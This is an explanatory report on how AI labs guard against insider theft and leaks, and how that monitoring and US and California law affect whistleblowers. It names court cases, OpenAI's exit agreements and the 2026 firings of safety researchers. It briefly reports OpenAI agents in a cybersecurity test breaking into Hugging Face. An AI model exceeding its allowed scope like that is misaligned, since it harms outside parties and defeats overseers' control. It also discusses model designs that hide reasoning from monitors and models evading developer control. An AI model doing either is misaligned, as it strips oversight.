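# Insider-threat security at AI labs and protected whistleblowing

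## Why do AI labs guard against their own staff, and why might staff need to warn outsiders?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, depend on employees who have access to information that outsiders don't. An engineer may be able to open the files of a model that was very expensive to train, or may know an unpublished technique that made training cheaper, so labs have good reason to watch their staff. The same engineer may also be one of the few people who know that a safety test went badly or that nobody was watching while it ran, so the public sometimes has good reason to want staff to speak out.

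AI labs guard against insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages what the organisation protects. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition, written with US national security in mind, that covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so a researcher who talks too freely at a conference counts too. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. An employee who gives a journalist an internal memo about a danger may be doing both. A protected channel is a designated route for reports, with rules on confidentiality and against retaliation, so that people can raise an alarm without publishing anything.

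Three cases show how much these acts can differ. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of technical documents to a personal account while he was setting up his own AI company in China, where he meant to build a competing product. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. That leak contained contract terms and no technology, and it exposed how the company kept former staff quiet. Two months later The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from going to the authorities. The complaint covered much the same subject as the leak, but it went to an agency with the power to investigate, through a channel built for such complaints.

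### What a thief could take

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They take vast computing power to produce but almost none to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief would also escape the safeguards that the developer operates around it. The lab can close the account of a customer who tries to plan a cyberattack, but it cannot cut off someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere, and that person can retrain the model to stop refusing such requests. Once a copy has spread, no one can recall it. A theft could therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the company.

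Algorithmic secrets, a lab's unpublished knowledge of how to design and train its models, are harder to picture and to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a figure that helps show their value. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction in one year and an eightfold reduction in two. If that average held and the methods transferred intact, a rival who obtained two years' worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. These assumptions are generous because the figure describes progress across the whole field, not any one lab's private lead. Still, it explains why a few lines of code or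 the contents of a short conversation can be worth stealing.

Labs also protect details of their own security, such as which systems hold the weights, what the monitoring software misses, and which vulnerabilities remain unfixed. These details would be useful to both attackers and regulators. This is where the need for secrecy conflicts most directly with the need to warn outsiders, because an employee can hardly report that a lab guards its weights badly without describing the weakness.

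### How labs restrict and watch their staff

The basic control is restricted access, which lets people open only the files and systems their work requires. Compartments also divide the research, so that people on one project do not learn the methods of another. Logging records who opened, copied or searched for what, and insider-threat monitoring means reviewing these logs, along with devices and communications, for signs of theft or leaking. Device checks can block unapproved software or flag a large upload from a company laptop. Vetting checks a person's background before the lab grants access, and confidentiality contracts continue to bind staff to secrecy after they leave.

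In 2024 most of this was still advice. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) set out five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. It urged labs to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and set up insider-threat programmes. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scheme to algorithmic secrets and found the task more intrusive, because weights are stored on servers, while methods are found in documents, chat threads and people's heads. Experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or getting one to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. The team's third level already calls for formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme.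 The fourth and fifth may require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. With these restrictions a lab would begin to resemble a weapons laboratory, and the team acknowledges that they would reshape daily work.

As of late 2026, labs have adopted more of these measures than they had in 2024, though unevenly. Twelve companies have published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's policy requires stronger security when its models reach certain capability thresholds. When the company moved to a higher standard in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to approve access to model weights and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic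 is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promised controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) similarly estimates that the leading companies as a group are at roughly RAND's third security level, which protects against criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not governments. Insider risk also extends beyond employees to contractors. The same paper describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

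OpenAI was late to repair its internal security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, based on five people familiar with the company's practices, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density once gave some protection, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. In August 2026, according to one person familiar with the matter, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

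### Two insider cases

Ding's case is the closest to a settled example of theft. Trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* showed that he uploaded the documents to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. They described the chips, networking hardware and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. According to the 2024 indictment, he first pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs into an AI supercomputer of his own. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

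In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is now appealing to restore the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former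 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The OpenAI case is more recent and much less certain. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), office cameras had captured Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television, and that he had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it used its own models to trace the device to him. It fired him,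 and the FBI arrested him on October 9. A court filing said he had searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. They have not charged him with theft or espionage, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. On November 24 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says this was because there was insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer's motion had stated that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's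 *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. The next day they asked the court to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. He was due in court on that request on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

On the evidence so far, neither man took model weights, so the insider harm that labs fear most is still a prediction. But the cases support RAND's point about people. Ding had legitimate access to much of what he copied, and a hidden microphone can pick up conversations, which file permissions don't protect.

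### What it cost to leave OpenAI and speak

A lab can protect all of these things with a duty of confidentiality, but in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking for much more. The exit papers that Piper described contained a non-disparagement agreement, which permanently barred former employees who signed it from criticizing the company. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work, which for many people at OpenAI was most of what they owned.

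Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance there, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He declined to sign, though he expected to forfeit equity that by his own account made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million. He had no leaked or stolen material to publish or sell, and was willing to lose the equity so that he could criticise the company freely.

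OpenAI backed down within days of the first Vox story. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in the papers and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement terms except where both sides had made the promise. Kokotajlo kept his stake, and in June he joined other current and former lab employees in signing the "Right to Warn" letter.

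Altman's point that the company never carried out the threat deserves some weight, but not much, because a clause of this kind takes effect when a departing employee reads it and decides to keep quiet. The clause is also hard to defend as a security measure, since forbidding someone to say that management is reckless protects management rather than technical secrets such as training methods.

### Warnings that stayed inside

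One reply is that staff should raise concerns internally, which doesn't require revealing secrets to outsiders. The people who described the shared code repository also said that OpenAI staff had repeatedly taken security concerns to top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes this and says that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and states. The employees who complained were asking for tighter controls, so it is hard to separate staff who complain from staff who care about secrecy.

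A second set of warnings concerned the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed the e-mails.

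The two employees identified a weakness in the stage of work where the failure later occurred, and they reported it to people who had the authority to fix it but also wanted the models released on schedule. After that answer, the employees could either drop the matter or look for someone outside the company, and nearly everything they would have needed to tell an outsider was confidential. The episode does not establish that the e-mails predicted the breach, or that better monitoring would certainly have stopped it. Large companies receive many warnings, and reporters tend to go back for the ones that came true.

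## How can security monitoring deter legitimate warnings?

An employee whose managers have dismissed a warning can still take it outside the company, but the controls that catch thieves make doing so riskier. Suppose six people opened an internal report on a failed safety test, and a month later a regulator asks the lab about that test. Even if the regulator never reveals who complained, the lab can get the six names from its access logs and may be able to narrow them to one by searching their messages. The Information has reported that OpenAI's security staff speed up this kind of search with a version of ChatGPT that can read internal Slack messages, e-mails and documents. They give it a published news article, and it identifies the files that contain the same information and the people who had access to them. This method works equally well whether the article revealed a chip design or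 a danger to the public.

Careful whistleblowers also behave much like leakers. Someone who plans to report a danger needs evidence, so they may open files outside their usual work and save copies in case the originals change. They may also contact a lawyer or an outside expert on an encrypted app. Linwei Ding also opened and copied files, and hid what he was doing. Monitoring software records what employees do, but not why. The more thoroughly an employee documents a problem, the more suspicious their record looks, while a colleague who only complains about it in conversation leaves no record.

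Compartments cause a different problem by reducing the number of people who know enough to report anything. If each employee who learns of a danger has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is about 89 percent when ten people know and 36 percent when only two know. If fear of detection halves each person's chance of reporting to 10 percent, those figures fall to 65 percent and 19 percent. Compartments also add to that fear, because an employee in a group of two knows that management will have only two suspects. The figures are only illustrative, since real colleagues influence one another, but they show how compartments and fear make each other worse.

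Broad or unsettled rules on confidential information can also deter warnings. Busy people forward documents to the wrong list and discuss work on personal phones, so under such rules a company that looks closely at almost anyone will find a breach. It can then dismiss a troublesome employee for the breach, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. This can frighten staff even when managers act in good faith, if staff are unsure which ordinary habits could later count against them.

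### An example with assumed numbers

How much this harms would-be reporters depends on how often monitoring wrongly flags them as thieves. The table below considers a hypothetical lab with 5,000 staff. Every figure in its first three columns is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Group | Staff | Share the system flags | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 5 | 80% | 4 |
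| Preparing a lawful report | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Neither | 4,975 | 1% | about 50 |
| Total | 5,000 | | about 64 |

The system performs well, catching four of the five thieves and flagging only 1 percent of ordinary staff. But because thieves are so rare, only one in sixteen flagged people is a thief. The system flags ten would-be reporters and four thieves, and it is 50 times as likely to flag a would-be reporter as an ordinary colleague.

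That ratio depends only on the assumed flag rates of 50 percent and 1 percent, not on the headcounts. If the lab could tell reporters from thieves well enough to flag only 5 percent of reporters, the ratio would drop to five and the list would contain one reporter, and the lab would still catch as many thieves. It is unclear whether any lab can do this, and the overlap in behaviour suggests it would be hard with access logs alone.

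Catching the four thieves in the table is a good reason to monitor, because a single stolen copy of a dangerous model could do enormous harm. Someone who worries mainly about theft may think this easily justifies putting ten honest people through an awkward interview. But that comparison leaves out the warnings that monitoring deters. If staff know that preparing a report carries an even chance of drawing the security team's attention, some will never start, and the lab will have no record of the warnings it didn't get. One of those might have concerned a weakness that a thief later used. The size of that loss depends on how the lab treats the people it flags and how strongly people react to being watched.

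### What studies of surveillance have measured

Researchers call the reaction a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Much of the best-known evidence concerns government surveillance after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency collected communications. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views had been rising, but they dropped sharply after the revelations and then continued to decline. The study is valuable because it measured what people did, but reading an encyclopaedia article is very different from reporting an employer, and other events may have changed what people wanted to read.

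In a 2013 survey of about 520 American writers by PEN America, a writers' association, roughly one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking on a particular topic because of surveillance. The answers are self-reported, and writers who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder reduced their willingness to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them. If the same is true at AI labs, the staff who most support strict security could be among the quickest to fall silent under it. This is speculative, since the participants didn't risk a job or a lawsuit, and commenting on Facebook is much less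 serious than reporting a dangerous model.

These studies give reason to expect some chilling at labs, but they don't show how much. The effect might be stronger there because an employer can monitor more of a person's working life than most governments do, and can fire them within the hour. But lab staff often have savings and other job offers, and many do speak out. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

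### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI gave its staff a more direct reason for caution when it fired three safety researchers on October 1, 2026. Tomek Korbak worked on methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning and was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and on getting companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the programme that prepares OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), all three had been fighting inside the company to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

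On September 1 The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source. That month its security team called the three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gives this sequence, summarising The Wall Street Journal's reporting. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them a day after finding the recorder in its conference room, but the interviews had started earlier, so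 that discovery can't have set off the investigation.

A spy would use disappearing messages, but so would a careful person who discusses sensitive safety work and doesn't want a lost phone to expose it. The setting also destroys evidence that could settle the matter, including any messages that might have cleared the sender. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at the time, and that OpenAI had itself let METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. So the company had approved some contact with Greenblatt's employer, and the dispute is about where that approval ended.

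OpenAI first said it had fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. On October 9 it added that the researchers had broken clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't specify what any of them had done.

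The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their answer, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information and said they didn't know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also mentioned a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

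Their individual accounts differ considerably. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, the company was writing its policies as it went along, and he did his best to follow them as they stood. However, OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face case in its explanation to Forlini. Either Korbak misunderstood what he heard, or the company gave him a more specific reason than it gave the public.

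Balesni said that OpenAI had fired him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". His work on an agreement between companies would have been hard to do without such conversations. He said he had coordinated the work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If the board members and executives confirmed this, it would be strong evidence in his favour, although it wouldn't show that he had removed enough detail.

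Wang's case concerned an executive's e-mail account. She said she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. By her account, IT didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is the whole story, OpenAI treated a self-reported mistake as grounds for dismissal, which would be bad for security as well as for candour, because security teams depend on people reporting their mistakes quickly.

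The case fits the part of the monitoring argument about rules best. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess where the line is. OpenAI maintains that the policies were clear. Comparing dated copies of the policies with what each researcher sent to whom would do much to settle this. The phone inspections also bear on anonymity, since an employee who expects the security team to ask for a personal phone has few private ways left to seek advice. But compartments play no visible role in the case, and none of the three claims to have been formally reporting wrongdoing. They describe the contacts as ordinary work. The case is therefore better evidence about informal conversations between lab staff and outside experts than about whistleblowing in the strict sense.

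OpenAI's dismissals may also have been justified. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information at the centre of the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and a company can reasonably dismiss people who pass such details to outsiders without permission. Even justified dismissals could frighten colleagues, who can't see the evidence and have to judge from rumour. Wang told them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, a warning that may add to their fear even if it is sincere.

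Many warnings do not require this kind of detail. An employee can report that nobody monitored a test, or that executives overruled a safety team, without revealing any weights or training methods. *Pacing the Frontier* made its case without any company's secrets. But these researchers were concerned about designs that hide a model's reasoning. To warn convincingly about such a design, someone has to disclose something about it, and that may be exactly what a competitor would like to know.

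On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier inquiry had left out the two employees' e-mails about poor monitoring. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer eleven sets of questions by November 13.

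Calling the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" goes further than the known facts allow. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and if that's true, they didn't use it to blow the whistle. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, withheld judgement on the firings for lack of facts, though he doubted that any law protects disclosures to private safety groups. OpenAI has not published what it believes the three shared, which rules it believes they broke or what it found on their phones, and nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. It is understandably difficult for OpenAI to publish its evidence, because proving that someone leaked a secret can mean revealing it. The researchers also can't publish their messages to show they were harmless without risking a further breach.

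### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. By his account, the detail OpenAI considered confidential was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) OpenAI also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that he expected AGI to become a government project.

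According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner maintained that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. Thezvi thought the charges looked as though the company had searched Aschenbrenner's records for an offence and found only trifles. That is a fair reading if Aschenbrenner's account is complete, but most of the details come from him.

He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign states was much too weak. He says the company told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

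Insiders like Aschenbrenner want more security, as did the employees who complained about the shared code repository. Defenders of strict monitoring can cite them as evidence against the view that safety researchers resent being watched, but this doesn't show that they can speak safely. If Aschenbrenner is right about the memo, asking for better security made his punishment worse.

The two disputes closely resemble each other. In both, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing too much with outside experts, and the researchers replied that everyone worked that way. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner described the supposedly secret line, so outsiders can judge how much it mattered, which no one can yet do for the 2026 case.

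Two disputes at OpenAI are still thin evidence that the company singles out people who raise concerns. Safety researchers have press contacts and the public cares about their work, so their dismissals make news, while the firing of an engineer who sent a file to a friend probably gets no coverage. To find out whether OpenAI is harsher with its critics, we would need to know how many employees it has caught sharing similar material and what happened to those who had never raised concerns.

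## Which disclosures does the law protect when they contain company secrets?

Whistleblower law covers protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it concerns, who receives it and who makes it. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, says lawmakers have to settle all three. The law offers little protection for conversations that are part of ordinary work, which is how the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 describe their outside contacts.

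An employee who hands over a confidential document risks being fired for reporting and sued for revealing its contents. Different laws govern these two risks, so protection against one may not cover the other.

### What US law protects now

No single federal law covers whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has usually legislated for one industry at a time, often after a scandal. The collapse of the energy company Enron, for example, led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken the law, but that rule doesn't extend to AI labs. Most state laws protect only reports of a suspected violation of the law, though New York's is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz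 and Koch, 2026). California's general whistleblower statute has the same limit. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) called that statute the most important existing protection for staff at the leading labs, though Bullock and Arnold wrote before the state passed its AI law.

A federal contracting law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, may also protect staff at labs with government contracts. It protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers, among others. A lab could dispute whether the law covers dangers unrelated to its government work. A bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House calendar for November 30, according to Newsroom America.

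The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they include the secret in a court filing made under seal. This immunity matters because trade-secret theft is a serious crime, as Linwei Ding's convictions show.

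The immunity does not stop a company from firing the person who made the disclosure, or excuse breaking into files. It also depends on a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a serious but lawful danger can't rely on it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". They would only need to reasonably believe that what they reported fitted one of these definitions.

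The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. An engineer who reports that model weights could leave the lab unnoticed would therefore not have to show that anyone broke a law or that managers responded badly. The bill would probably have protected the complaints that OpenAI staff made to top leaders about lax security, as well as Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft, if he sent it to someone with authority to act. The bill is useful to people who care mainly about keeping secrets, because it protects employees who report that a lab is guarding its secrets poorly.

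Reports of other dangers face a harder test. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to address both the danger and the company's response, and the company could call almost any response appropriate, however cosmetic. They recommend protecting reports of the danger itself.

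The wording has some merit, because every leading model poses some danger, and a lab that is handling that danger competently could fairly object if an employee reported it as misconduct. But the requirement that a danger be substantial and specific already excludes vague fears. The extra words also create a problem for the first person to raise an alarm, since a company that has only just heard of a danger hasn't yet had time to respond badly.

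The bill allows reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and members or committees of Congress. Inside the company, an employee could go to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate or stop the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a lab's models or investigate its incidents.

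Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and show that their report contributed to it. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that the bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme.

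Employees could miss the bill's deadline for complaining about retaliation. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing a lawsuit within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering it, whichever is later, up to a limit of ten years. But an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the bill borrows the department's procedure from a law for airline workers, which allows only 90 days for the initial complaint. Someone who relied on the longer deadlines might therefore lose the right to sue.

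No contract or company policy could waive these rights. A lab could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish an employee for a protected report, and it could not force the employee into arbitration, a private alternative to court, before they sought relief.

Protection is less clear for disclosures that contain trade secrets. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and has no provision on trade secrets, which the law protects even if an employee has signed no contract. An engineer might, for example, send a senator a document that describes a danger that breaks no law and also reveals how the model works. A poor response to that danger would count as an "AI violation", but nothing in the bill makes such a response illegal. The company could therefore argue that the engineer suspected no violation of law, so had no trade-secret immunity and did not act lawfully.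 A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the engineer would have to decide whether to send the document without knowing how a court would rule. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 immunity to every report that the bill protects.

### The other federal proposals

S. 1792 has wide support but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published a list of 22 groups that back it, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending on January 3, 2027.

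In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to speed up passage by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The amendment had not become law by early December, when Congress was still deciding what to include in the defence bill.

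The Great American AI Act is broader than S. 1792, but its whistleblower protection is weaker. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft for comment on June 4, 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft offers much the same remedies as S. 1792 but covers only reports that a company has violated federal AI law, so it would not protect an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

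Another part of the draft would ease this limit by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reported that a lab had broken its framework would be reporting a legal violation. Luskin wants S. 1792 to cover breaches of internal safety rules too, which she thinks would have protected employees who complained about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Neither change would protect an employee who reports a danger that the company's rules don't cover.

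For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state protections against retaliation into national standards. That is doubtful for California, whose law protects disclosures of some dangers that break no rule. If the override reached California's whistleblower provisions, some lab employees could lose protection they have now.

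Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from it, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the bill is called, would let members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, including the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model. Confidentiality would help, but it would not by itself stop a lab from firing a sender it identified. The bill would override new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, a list that does not include whistleblowing.

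In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator probably qualifies, but an engineer who discovers a problem while working to speed up training may not. Contractors and outside auditors don't qualify.

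These employees can report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Gantt points out a chatbot that contributed to users' psychotic episodes would probably not meet this test, though S. 1792 would treat it as a danger to public health.

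The act protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. These requirements make it harder for a manager to hide a complaint, but anonymity offers little protection when few people know the facts.

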